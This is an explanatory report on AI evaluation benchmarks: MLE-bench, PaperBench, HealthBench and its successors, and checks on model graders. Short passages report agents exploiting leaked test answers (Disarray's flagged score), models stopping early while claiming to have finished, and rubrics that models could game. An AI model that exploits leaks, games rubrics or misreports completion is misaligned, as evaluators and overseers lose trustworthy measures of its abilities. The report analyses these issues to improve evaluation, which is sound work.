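Memory is harder to detect because a model could remember the idea behind a winning solution and write new code for it. Chan and colleagues measured how familiar GPT-4o's base model was with each competition by averaging the probabilities it assigned to each successive word or word fragment in the competition's main page and five most popular discussion posts. A model tends to assign higher probabilities to text it has seen in training. Chan and colleagues found no link between familiarity and performance.

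The MLE-bench team also rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to remove names and other clues to their origin. GPT-4o won medals in 8.4% of attempts with the rewritten descriptions and 8.5% with the originals. The standard errors allow a true difference of about two percentage points, so the test rules out a large effect from recognising the competitions but not a modest one. The rewritten molecule task also kept its original file names and column headings, so a model could still have recognised it.

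These checks apply to GPT-4o, and Chan and colleagues make no guarantees about later models. Contamination is a risk because most of the new test sets come from public training data, so their answers are on the internet. In early experiments, GPT-4's base model could reproduce several rows of a well-known Kaggle data set about the *Titanic*.

### Why these medals differ from human medals

Chan and colleagues note that o1-preview won an average of seven gold medals on MLE-bench, and that a person needs five to become a Kaggle Grandmaster. They caution that the agent faced slightly different data and grading code, that some of the original competitions awarded no medals, and that the agent could use methods that were not available to many of the human competitors.

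The distribution of medals suggests that these differences matter. Gold is the rarest medal among people in a large competition, but o1-preview won gold in 9.4% of its attempts, silver in 4.1% and bronze in 3.4%. When it won a medal, it usually scored near the top. Newer methods may have made some old competitions easy, which would explain this pattern, but flaws in the data could also produce it. Across the models tested, agents won medals in competitions from 2013 to 2022 but struggled with later ones, which were often harder.

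Other differences favoured people. Kaggle contestants often have weeks or months. They can usually submit up to five entries a day and see how each scores on the public leaderboard. The agents had one day and could check only whether a file was valid.

The choice of competitions also affects how well agents appear to perform against humans. Weco AI claimed that its agent, AIDE, beat more than half of human competitors on a set of Kaggle data-science competitions. Chan and colleagues found that the best models available at the time would have beaten the median team in only about 10% of the MLE-bench competitions.

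A Kaggle leaderboard ranks whoever entered the competition at the time. The entrants are not a sample of machine-learning researchers, and the ranking does not show how such researchers would do today with the same tools as the agent. Some developers have still claimed more than the medals can support. *The FM Agent* (2025), for example, presents its agent's medals as a sign that the agent can outperform most human machine-learning researchers on some complex tasks.

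### Scores and faults since release

By February 2026, the best score on the public leaderboard in OpenAI's *MLE-Bench* repository was 77.8%, from Disarray, an agent combining four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The leaderboard marks this result for known leakage because the agent's developers reported that it had used leaked test answers. The best unmarked score was 61.3%, shared by two agents based mainly on Gemini 3 Pro. These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, so current models may do better.

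The MLE-bench leaderboard compares whole agents more than models. Four entries that use Gemini 2.5 Pro score from 38.7% to 59.6%, and o1-preview's score rose from 17.1% with AIDE to 22.4% with a newer scaffold.

OpenAI lists known problems with 11 of the 75 competitions. In four of them, files available to the agent reveal the answers or enough information to achieve a near-perfect score. In one of these, the agent has to predict which online requests for a free pizza succeeded, but the data includes a column for the giver's name. An ordinary learning algorithm would quickly discover that this column predicts success, so an agent could exploit it without intending to cheat. In three other competitions, the top and median leaderboard scores are so close that a tiny improvement can turn an average result into a medal. OpenAI made errors in preparing the data for the remaining four. In the molecule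 competition, for example, one of the files leaves out the molecules in the test set.

The four leaks could add at most 5.3 percentage points to a score. Without them, Disarray would therefore still have won medals in at least 72% of attempts, unless it also exploited leaks that OpenAI has not listed. The problem is worse in the "Lite" version, which OpenAI suggests for testers with smaller budgets, because five of its 22 competitions are on the list of known problems. OpenAI has postponed the repairs to a second version because fixing the competitions now would mean new results could not be compared with those already on the leaderboard.

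MLE-bench covers only part of AI research. Its competitions come with a clear question, a clean data set and a fixed measure of success, whereas researchers often have to work out all three themselves. *FML-bench* (2025) adds that MLE-bench's emphasis on managing data and formatting submissions may draw attention away from understanding of machine learning. Competitions that require new research methods have proved harder for agents. On the seven competitions in *MLRC-Bench*, the best-performing agent closed only 9.3% of the gap between a baseline solution and the top human score. That agent used an experimental Gemini model from late 2024, so the result is better evidence of how the tasks differ than of what agents can do now.

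### PaperBench's task

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is a test that is closer to research. The agent receives one of 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning and must reproduce its experiments from scratch. It also gets a short addendum in which the paper's original authors clarify unclear points. It may browse the web but may not use the original authors' code or anyone else's replication. Starace and colleagues searched the logs of 646 runs for forbidden websites and gave zero to the ten runs that had used them.

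The agent has to submit its code with a script, `reproduce.sh`, that runs all the experiments. The testers then copy its work to a fresh computer and run the script there, so results typed in by hand don't count. They allowed 12 hours for this step, but the scripts ran for an average of only five and a half minutes, which suggests that few of the agents were attempting the full experiments.

Starace and colleagues excluded papers from PaperBench if they required training across several machines, depended on closed models such as GPT-4, or needed new data from people. These rules make replication practical, but they also mean that PaperBench doesn't test the large-scale training that leading AI companies do.

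### The tree of requirements

Two research engineers drafted a rubric for each paper and then revised it with one of the paper's authors. Starace and colleagues approached 42 authors to find 20 who would take part. Each rubric took weeks to finish and is hidden from the agent.

A rubric has the shape of a tree. At the root is the goal of replicating the paper's main contributions. The branches divide this goal into smaller and smaller requirements, ending in leaves that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total, ranging from 69 for one paper to 1,963 for another. There are three types, which Starace and colleagues illustrate with a paper on predicting which examples a language model will forget when its developers update it:

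- A Code Development leaf asks whether the code appears to do something correctly, such as generating a model's predictions on a particular test set. There are 3,674 of these.
- An Execution leaf asks whether the script actually ran something, such as the evaluation of one forecasting method on every combination of model and data in the paper. There are 4,076.
- A Result Match leaf asks whether the output agrees with a finding in the paper, such as that removing one part of the method makes its forecasts worse. There are 566.

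A model grader, which Starace and colleagues call the judge, marks each leaf as 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. They used OpenAI's o3-mini, which agreed reasonably well with human experts. The score of every other point in the tree is the weighted average of the scores directly below it:

S = (w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + wₙSₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Suppose the root has two branches, weighted 2 and 1, and the leaves within each branch count equally. If half the leaves in the first branch and all the leaves in the second pass, the branches score 0.5 and 1. The root's score is (2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 3 = 0.67, so the agent gets 67% for that paper.

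The number of leaves in a branch doesn't affect the branch's share of the score. If the second branch had only one leaf, that leaf would still count for a third of the total. The weights reflect how important a requirement is to the paper, not how hard it is to meet. An agent can therefore score 67% after doing much less than 67% of the work. An agent's benchmark score is its average over the 20 papers, so each paper counts equally however many leaves it has.

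### Results and the comparison with people

Starace and colleagues gave each agent up to 12 hours per paper and tried two scaffolds. BasicAgent let the model end its own run. IterativeAgent removed that option and prompted the model to take one step at a time.

| Model | BasicAgent (%) | IterativeAgent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0 | 16.1 |
| o1 | 13.2 | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0 | |
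| GPT-4o | 4.1 | |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2 | |
| o3-mini | 2.6 | 8.5 |

With BasicAgent, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, claiming that it had finished or had hit a problem it couldn't solve. IterativeAgent nearly doubled o1's score but lowered Claude's, so which model came first depended on the scaffold. These results are from April 2025, and developers have since replaced all these models.

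For a human comparison, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in machine learning. Three people attempted each of four papers, working part-time, and after a week only the person with the best attempt continued. On the three papers that people worked on for 48 hours, the best attempts averaged 41.4%, compared with 26.6% for o1. In the first hours o1 was ahead because it could write a lot of code while people were still reading the paper. But its score barely rose after the first hour, and people overtook it after about a day.

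The comparison favours people in two ways. It uses the best of three human attempts but o1's average, and participants worked on the papers they felt most confident about. They could also use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, so their score doesn't measure what people can do alone. The change over time is still informative, because the participants kept improving their work on the second day and o1 mostly did not.

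### Credit for code that reproduces nothing

Most of the credit on PaperBench came from code that the judge had read and approved, not from reproduced results. The scores by type of leaf make this clear:

| | Code Development (%) | Execution (%) | Result Match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, BasicAgent | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| o1, IterativeAgent | 43.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Best human attempts, three papers | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

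With IterativeAgent, o1 scored 24.4% overall but matched no results. Execution leaves contributed at most 4.5 points, so at least four-fifths of the score came from code that merely looked correct. The score therefore does not mean that o1 replicated about a quarter of the research.

Starace and colleagues defend partial credit because it lets scores improve gradually. If only matching results counted, almost every model would have scored close to zero, and the test could not have separated a model that wrote most of the necessary code from one that wrote none. That is a good reason to award partial credit, especially in a test meant to give early warning. But they also acknowledge that nobody can fully establish whether code is correct without running it. *MLRC-Bench* found that its model grader's ratings of how innovative a method was did not match how well the method performed, which is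 another reason to be cautious about using models to judge research code. The Result Match score is therefore the better guide to whether an agent can replicate research, while the overall score shows how far it got.

The best of three specialists had reproduced only about 9% of the findings by weight after two days, which shows how demanding the leaves for matching results are. Some of the experiments may take longer than two days to build and run.

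### Cost and the code-only variant

Running o1 for 12 hours costs about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20, and grading adds about $66 per paper. One full run costs roughly $9,300, before any repeats to average out luck. Starace and colleagues estimate that human grading would take 12 hours per paper, which comes to $1,200 at $100 an hour.

OpenAI also released PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades only the Code Development leaves and never runs the submission. It needs no GPU, cuts the cost of grading to about $10 per paper, and should halve the cost of running the agent. On this version, o1 scored 43.4%, but its scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.48, so variation in one accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the other. Code-Dev can help developers cheaply check whether an agent writes plausible research code, but it omits the only parts of PaperBench that check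 whether the code works.

Cost has already led some researchers to use the weaker test. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a small subset of Code-Dev and stopped its agents after an hour, citing the finding that longer runs had brought little improvement. The one-hour limit was reasonable for the agents of early 2025, but it would hide any progress newer agents have made in sustained work, where people had beaten o1.

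### Use in the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and made AI self-improvement one of the three categories of risk it tracks, alongside biological and chemical capability and cybersecurity. The first system card (a safety report on a new model) under the revised framework covered o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI judged that neither model reached the "High" threshold in any category.

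OpenAI came to use MLE-bench and PaperBench as evidence on AI self-improvement. The GPT-5.2 system card lists them beside OpenAI PRs and OpenAI-Proof Q&A, two tests based on the company's own engineering and research work. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of the model for programming, OpenAI used MLE-bench-30 and PaperBench-10, which have 30 and 10 tasks instead of the original 75 and 20. These smaller benchmarks cost less to run but give noisier scores. For an agent that wins medals about half the time, the standard error on 30 independent competitions is about nine percentage points. Their scores also can't be compared with the public leaderboard or with the PaperBench results from April 2025.

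OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) concluded that the model had no plausible chance of reaching the High threshold for self-improvement. The card also cautions that OpenAI's evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts, longer runs or a different scaffold could bring out more. On PaperBench, for example, switching from BasicAgent to IterativeAgent, which changed both the prompts and the model's freedom to stop early, raised o1's score from 13.2% to 24.4%.

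## Health conversations scored by rubric: HealthBench and its successors

In HealthBench, as in PaperBench, a model grader checks open-ended work against many small criteria. HealthBench's rubrics are flat lists instead of trees, and some criteria subtract points. The same is true of its successors, HealthBench Professional and MentalHealthBench.

### Conversations and criteria

Older medical tests of language models mostly used multiple-choice questions, often from doctors' exams. Fierce Healthcare quotes Ethan Goh, who directs a Stanford group that evaluates AI, as saying that models were scoring close to 100% on these tests. Exam questions also supply the relevant facts, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a headache may leave out an important one.

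OpenAI generated some of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations synthetically and got others from people trying to expose weaknesses in models. The conversations span 49 languages and 26 medical specialties, and the user may be a layperson or a health professional. OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty, so a HealthBench score doesn't estimate how often a model answers ordinary health questions well.

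Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, which documents a version of the test published by the UK's AI Security Institute, gives their sizes:

| Theme | What a good reply does | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | Adapts to local conditions and resources | 1,097 |
| Responding under uncertainty | Handles ambiguous symptoms and unsettled evidence | 1,071 |
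| Expertise-tailored communication | Matches the user's level of knowledge | 919 |
| Context seeking | Notices missing information and asks for it | 594 |
| Emergency referrals | Recognises emergencies and directs the user to care | 482 |
| Health data tasks | Handles clinical notes and structured data | 477 |
| Response depth | Gives as much detail as the task needs | 360 |

The 262 physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. Each of the 48,562 criteria also belongs to one of five axes: completeness (39%), accuracy (33%), context awareness (16%), communication quality (8%) and instruction following (4%). An accurate but brief reply can therefore lose many points.

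OpenAI also released two subsets. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations and uses only criteria for 34 important behaviours on which physicians strongly agreed. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 especially difficult conversations.

### From criteria to a score

The grader receives the conversation, the model's reply and a single criterion, and decides whether the reply meets it. It then does the same for the next criterion. OpenAI used GPT-4.1 for this and reported that it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. The score for a conversation is

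score = (p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + pₙmₙ) / P

where pᵢ is the number of points for criterion i, mᵢ is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if it doesn't, and P is the total of the positive points only.

Suppose a user writes that her father's speech has suddenly become slurred and one side of his face is drooping. An invented rubric for this conversation could have three criteria:

- +10 points for telling her to call an ambulance at once
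- +5 points for telling her to note when the symptoms began
- −8 points for suggesting that she give him aspirin, which could worsen a bleed in the brain

A reply that recommends both the ambulance and the aspirin meets the first and third criteria. It scores (10 − 8) / (10 + 5) = 2/15, or about 0.13. Without the aspirin recommendation, it would score 10/15, or about 0.67.

A conversation's score can also be negative. If the reply suggested only the aspirin, it would score −8/15, or −0.53. The benchmark score is the average over all the conversations, clipped to the range 0 to 1, so a negative average would become 0. Because OpenAI clips only the average, a harmful reply can offset points earned in other conversations. For example, one perfect reply and one reply at −0.53 average 0.23. If OpenAI had clipped each conversation separately, they would average 0.5, because the aspirin reply would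 score 0, the same as an empty one.

The same penalty lowers the score more when a conversation has fewer positive points. An eight-point penalty is more than half of the 15 points available here, but only 16% of the total in a conversation with 50 positive points. A reply loses no points for a harmful error that no criterion covers.

### Scores at release and since

OpenAI's o3 led at release. The scores below come from The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* and from Inspect Evals, which lists OpenAI's original figures beside its own:

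| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | Error rate on HealthBench Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.60 | 0.32 | |
| Grok 3 | 0.54 | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| o1 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.32 | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.16 | | |

Gemini 2.5 Pro beat o1 by ten points on the full benchmark, but the two had the same error rate on behaviours that physicians agreed were important. Most of Gemini's lead probably came from other criteria. Smaller models also did well for their price. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano scored higher than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and was 25 times as cost-effective.

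These scores also depend on the grader. Inspect Evals reran the test with the smaller GPT-4o mini as grader. On all 5,000 conversations, GPT-4o again scored 0.32, but GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 0.16 to 0.22. On a sample of 250, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 0.35 to 0.39, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 0.52 to 0.47 and o3 from 0.60 to 0.51. On 250 conversations from the Hard subset, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 0.02 to 0.21. Low scores tended to rise and high scores to fall, as one would expect from a grader that makes more random mistakes. The samples and the version of Gemini also changed, so the grader may not account for every difference.

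This makes later progress hard to follow. In December 2025, GPT-5.1 scored 0.502 in the same 250-conversation setup, compared with 0.505 for o3. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.443 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.415. The standard errors are about 0.02. GPT-5.1 may have been no better than o3 at these conversations, or GPT-4o mini may have been too weak a grader to detect an improvement.

LLM Stats' *HealthBench Hard* ranks Meta's Muse Spark first of six models on the Hard subset at 42.8%, about 11 points above o3's score at release. The site collects scores from elsewhere and gives the wrong size for the subset, so it is a weak source. LLM Stats' *HealthBench Consensus* lists only one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant, at 94.7%. If both figures are right, the Consensus subset has little room left to separate leading models, but the Hard subset has plenty.

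### Worst-case reliability

A good average can hide a rare dangerous reply, so OpenAI also measured how good a model's least helpful replies are. Suppose one model scores 0.6 every time it answers a question. Another scores 0.7 in nine replies out of ten and −0.3 in the tenth. Both average 0.6. If each answers the question k times, the worst reply from the first model still scores 0.6, but the expected score of the worst reply from the second is

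0.7 × 0.9ᵏ − 0.3 × (1 − 0.9ᵏ)

This is 0.29 for five replies. The Decoder reports that OpenAI found major improvements in its newer models' worst replies but said more work was needed.

Rare failures matter because more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). If each asked one question and one reply in 10,000 were dangerous, 23,000 people a week would receive a dangerous reply. A failure that rare would not be detectable in an average over 5,000 conversations.

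### The comparison with physicians

OpenAI also had physicians write replies to HealthBench conversations. Physicians working without AI scored 0.13. Those who could start from replies by GPT-4o and o1-preview, OpenAI's models as of September 2024, scored 0.31, higher than the models' own replies. Those who could start from replies by GPT-4.1 and o3, the models as of April 2025, scored 0.48, while the models' replies scored 0.49 on their own.

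HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that models "already outperform experts in writing responses to examples tested in our benchmark". This conclusion covers only written responses to the benchmark's examples, and OpenAI acknowledged that doctors don't usually write chat-style replies to medical questions. They can examine a patient, order a test and ask another question before they give advice.

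The rubrics also reward thoroughness more than a busy doctor would. In Zheng, Li and colleagues' *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark from Alibaba with 30 criteria per case, physicians wrote answers to 285 cases and an independent group of physicians graded them. The answers met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria. Because physicians did the grading, errors by a model grader can't explain the low score. When physicians list everything a good answer could contain, most answers by other physicians leave out much of it. The physicians' score of 0.13 on HealthBench therefore doesn't mean that their advice was wrong 87% of the time.

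OpenAI's later comparison, published in June 2026, used physicians' judgments instead of rubric scores. Physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians then compared these with models' replies, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies above those of the physicians and older models, and found that it missed warning signs or failed to ask for needed context less often. These ratings are better evidence of physicians' preference for the model's written replies than the rubric scores are. However, OpenAI doesn't report whether the reviewers could tell which replies came from a model, and the comparison covers only written advice.

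### HealthBench Professional

HealthBench mostly covers health questions that people ask outside a hospital or clinic. HealthBench Professional, by Rebecca Soskin Hicks and colleagues at OpenAI, covers three kinds of clinicians' work: consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote its 525 conversations, and OpenAI put the scoring through several levels of physician review.

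OpenAI made the test hard on purpose. About a third of the conversations come from red teaming, in which physicians looked for weaknesses in the models. OpenAI also over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. For example, if a model scores 70 on ordinary conversations and 30 on hard ones, raising the share of hard conversations from 10% to 35% lowers its average from 66 to 56. If OpenAI judged difficulty by how badly its models did, the selection also put the models at a disadvantage in the comparison with physicians.

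OpenAI also adjusts scores on HealthBench Professional for length. A scoring system that adds up points favours long replies, because a reply that mentions ten possible causes of a symptom has more chances to meet a criterion than a reply that mentions three. The adjustment makes it harder to gain points simply by writing more.

The Decoder gives these scores from the launch, when OpenAI also introduced ChatGPT for Clinicians:

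| Source of the replies | Score | Difference from physicians |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 | +15.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | +4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | +0.1 |
| Physicians | 43.7 | 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 | −7.6 |

The physicians, who had unlimited time and web access, scored about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro and 15 points below ChatGPT for Clinicians. Relative to the models, they did much better than physicians had on the original HealthBench. The harder selection and the length adjustment could both have contributed.

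The same model produced the top two scores, so the 11-point gap between them comes from what OpenAI built around it, such as ChatGPT for Clinicians' ability to search millions of peer-reviewed sources and cite them. These additions raised the score far more than the move from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which added less than two points. It is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to a real clinic and how much comes from a product that happens to suit the test.

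The models scoring between 45.9 and 48.1 are too close to rank with confidence. Inspect Evals reports a standard error of about 1.9 points on 250 HealthBench conversations, which would fall to 1.3 on the 525 conversations here if scores varied as much. They probably vary more because the rubrics are short. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) counts 1,135 criteria, about two per conversation, compared with nearly ten in HealthBench. In a conversation with two criteria worth +5 each, a reply can score only 0, 0.5 or 1.

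A score of 59 is also a poor guide to how many replies are safe. Before launch, doctors tried ChatGPT for Clinicians in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work, and OpenAI reports that they rated 99.6% of the replies safe and accurate. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the benchmark, and a reply without errors can still lose points.

### Mental health

HealthBench has few conversations about the most dangerous mental-health situations. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), published in *BMJ Mental Health*, identifies 332 conversations about mental health among the 5,000. Postpartum depression accounts for 26.8% of them (about 89 conversations), suicidal crisis for 4.5% (about 15), eating disorders for 1.5% (about five) and psychosis for 0.9% (about three). If a model's scores on all three psychosis conversations fell from perfect to zero, its overall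 HealthBench score would fall by only 0.0006.

In a sample of 500 HealthBench conversations, the systems' mental-health scores ranged from 0.034 below their overall scores to 0.047 above. These gaps are small, but more than a quarter of the mental-health average comes from conversations about postpartum depression, so that average can't establish how a model responds to someone in psychosis. The article recommends separate results for each area and each kind of failure, as well as comparisons with human experts.

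MentalHealthBench covers this much more thoroughly, since more than a quarter of its conversations are emergencies. According to Diario TI, the benchmark's criteria assess behaviours that include asking for context, judging urgency, respecting the user's autonomy and checking beliefs against reality. OpenAI found that models had improved but still had trouble asking for the right context and matching a situation's urgency. It also warns that the mix of topics doesn't reflect how often they come up in ChatGPT.

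The benchmark has 5,262 criteria in eleven languages, and 39% of them are penalties. Dixit and Hosseini tested four models on it, using Qwen3.8 27B, a small model from Alibaba, as the grader. Scores ranged from 18.3 to 27.6. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 26.1, compared with 54.2 on HealthBench Professional with the same grader. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks and share of penalties, so the gap doesn't show that the model is half as good at mental health.

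### Expert opinion, guidelines and thresholds

HealthBench's rubrics depend on the judgment of the physicians who wrote them. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPS*, object that rubrics written by hand are subjective and hard to scale. They instead start from a clinical guideline, in which specialists summarise the evidence and recommend treatments. Software turns the guideline into questions. An AI agent then searches the guideline and related evidence, writes a full answer to each question and extracts the rubric criteria from that answer, with citations that a reader can check.

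The first release from Chen, Sun and colleagues has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria, all from one American guideline on lung cancer. Their automated method reached 90% agreement with clinicians in a validation. They did not test HealthBench, so they have no estimate of how often its criteria conflict with guidelines.

Guidelines can't replace expert opinion for much of what HealthBench tests. A guideline on lung cancer doesn't specify how to explain a scan to a frightened patient or which question to ask when someone leaves out their age. Guidelines also differ between countries, and global health is HealthBench's largest theme. Even in *GAPS*, the hardest questions concern cases where the evidence is sparse or conflicting. GPT-5 scored 0.45 on these, compared with 0.72 on factual questions. However, a citation would help with criteria that state a medical fact, such as a dose or a recommended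 interval between scans, because anyone could then check the criterion and update it when the advice changes.

*GAPS* also fails any reply that contains a critical safety error, whatever else the reply says. Under HealthBench's formula, the reply that recommended both an ambulance and aspirin still earned 2/15, because the good advice outweighed the bad. This scores a dangerous reply slightly above a useless one, though the partial credit may be reasonable if the user calls the ambulance and ignores the rest.

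Zheng and colleagues raise a related objection, that an average over criteria rewards scattered correct statements in a reply that leaves out an essential step. They give no credit to a reply that meets fewer than ten of their 30 criteria, roughly the average for physicians. Above that threshold, a reply that meets s criteria earns

(s − 9) / 21

so ten criteria earn 5%, 20 earn 52% and all 30 earn 100%. The 11 models they tested met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria, but scored only 17.8% to 32.9% with the threshold. The threshold has a weakness that HealthBench avoids. Every criterion counts equally, so a reply can pass while omitting the most important one. HealthBench's weights at least let a physician give the ambulance twice as many points as the time of onset.

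### Splitting bundled criteria

A medically sound criterion can still distort a score if it combines several requirements. About a third of the criteria in HealthBench Professional require "at least one of the following" or "all of the following". In September 2026, Dixit and Hosseini tested how much this wording affects scores.

They split each bundled criterion into separate ones, divided its points equally among them, and had the same grader mark the same replies again. Suppose a criterion gives nine points for mentioning at least one of three warning signs. A reply that mentions one earns nine points under the original rubric and three after the split. If the criterion requires all three signs, a reply that mentions two earns nothing under the original rubric and six points after the split. Splitting "at least one" criteria should therefore lower scores, and splitting "all" criteria should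 raise them. If the grader had only become stricter or more lenient, scores on both kinds of criteria would move in the same direction.

The results matched this prediction. In the conversations with an "at least one" criterion, splitting lowered Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's scores by 8.4 points when that model graded its own replies and by 15.9 points when GPT-5.4 graded them. Dixit and Hosseini give 15.9 points as their headline figure, but splitting the "all" criteria changed scores more, raising them by 18.9 points in the conversations that contained such criteria. The effects on the whole benchmark were smaller because many conversations contain no bundles.

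To compare models fairly, Dixit and Hosseini had two common graders mark replies from six models to the same 512 conversations:

| Model | Qwen3.8 27B as grader: original | Qwen3.8 27B as grader: split | GLM-5.3 Flash as grader: original | GLM-5.3 Flash as grader: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54.2 | 51.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 53.3 | 51.2 | 54.2 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 47.5 | 44.6 | 47.6 | 46.6 |
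| Qwen3.8 27B | 45.6 | 43.2 | 48.2 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 42.5 | 40.8 | 46.1 | 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 41.5 | 39.6 | 40.5 | 39.9 |

Splitting every bundle lowered scores by 0.6 to 2.9 points and left the ranking unchanged under both graders. Changing the grader had a larger effect, reversing the order of GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8 27B and shifting Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score by 3.6 points. Bundling therefore seems to matter little when comparing these models, but more when interpreting an absolute score.

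On MentalHealthBench, splitting bundled criteria mostly raised scores, by up to 1.8 points. More than half of its "at least one" criteria are penalties, compared with 11% in HealthBench Professional. A reply that makes one of three listed mistakes receives the full penalty under the original rubric but a third of it after the split.

The split version isn't necessarily more accurate. If any of three antibiotics would treat an infection, a reply that recommends one of them deserves full credit, and splitting the criterion would lower its score for not listing the others. But if the criterion lists three warning signs that a patient needs to know, partial credit makes more sense. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that it takes a clinician to decide whether a criterion should be split, and they did not have clinicians do so.

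They also had language models look for eight kinds of fault in the rubrics, but these results are much less reliable. GPT-5.4 flagged 29.6% of the criteria in HealthBench Professional as bundling separate requirements and 65.4% as too rigid or assessing the wrong thing. Across five judges, the share of bundled criteria ranged from 11.4% to 29.6%, and the share of conversations whose rubric a model could game ranged from 1.6% to 41.9%. The judges often disagreed about which criteria were faulty, although the same models agreed closely when they graded replies. A majority of the five still judged that 89.1% of the rubrics left out something the conversation called for. That is plausible, since there are only about two criteria per conversation, but no physician has checked it.

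The stable ranking covers six fairly small models. Dixit and Hosseini did not regrade the physicians' replies or those from ChatGPT for Clinicians, so the effect of bundling on that 15-point gap is unknown. Splitting "at least one" criteria would lower scores most for replies that mention only one item on a list. If physicians wrote more concisely than the models, their scores would probably fall further and the gap would widen.

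## How the model graders were checked

HealthBench, PaperBench and SimpleQA all use one language model to grade the output of another. A meta-evaluation tests the grader, usually by comparing its judgments with human judgments of the same outputs. How good a grader appears depends heavily on the method of comparison.

### Why raw agreement misleads

To check HealthBench's grader, physicians read models' replies and decided whether each one met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that 77% of these labels were "met". A program that always answered "met" would therefore agree with the physicians 77% of the time.

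Macro F1 gives such a program a low score. For each of the two verdicts, one calculates

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

where a is the number of times the grader gave that verdict correctly, b is the number of times it gave it wrongly, and c is the number of times it should have given it but didn't. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two results, so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one.

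Take 1,000 labels, of which 770 are "met" and 230 are "not met". For the program that always answers "met", the F1 for "met" is 1,540 / (1,540 + 230) = 0.87. It never answers "not met", so its F1 for that verdict is 0 and its macro F1 is about 0.44. Two other invented graders show how the measure behaves:

| Grader | Agreement (%) | F1 for "met" | F1 for "not met" | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
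| Always answers "met" | 77.0 | 0.87 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Answers "met" at random, 77% of the time | 64.6 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Right on 670 of the 770 and 125 of the 230 | 79.5 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.71 |

The last grader agrees with the physicians only 2.5 points more often than the program that reads nothing, but its macro F1 is far higher. Guessing scores about 0.5, so a macro F1 of 0.71 is less impressive than it sounds. The grader misses 105 of the 230 failures.

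### From spot checks to JudgeEval

The meta-evals in openai/evals use raw agreement, which OpenAI said should be close to 1.0. OpenAI's SQL example shows that this measure can favor a grader that accepts every answer. The real grader rejected five of 25 queries, but four of the five were probably right. If so, its verdict was correct on 21 queries, or 84%, while a grader that always answered "Correct" would have been right on 24, or 96%. Macro F1 reverses the order, with 0.62 for the real grader and 0.49 for the other, although a sample with only one faulty query can't establish much about either.

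SimpleQA's grader has an easier task, because it compares a reply with a short reference answer. The main evidence on its accuracy comes from the third trainer's 1,000 answers, of which it wrongly rejected 15 (1.5%). Wei and colleagues examined only the mismatches, so they would have missed any wrong answers that the grader accepted. The trainers' answers were also probably tidier than models' replies, which may hedge or give several possible answers.

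PaperBench needed a more careful check because its judge has to assess whole code repositories. For each leaf of the rubric, the judge receives the paper, the requirement and the relevant files. If the submission is too long to read at once, the judge ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ones. It then describes in writing what a correct solution should look like, compares this with the files and decides whether the submission meets the requirement. A second model, GPT-4o, converts the written verdict into a 0 or a 1.

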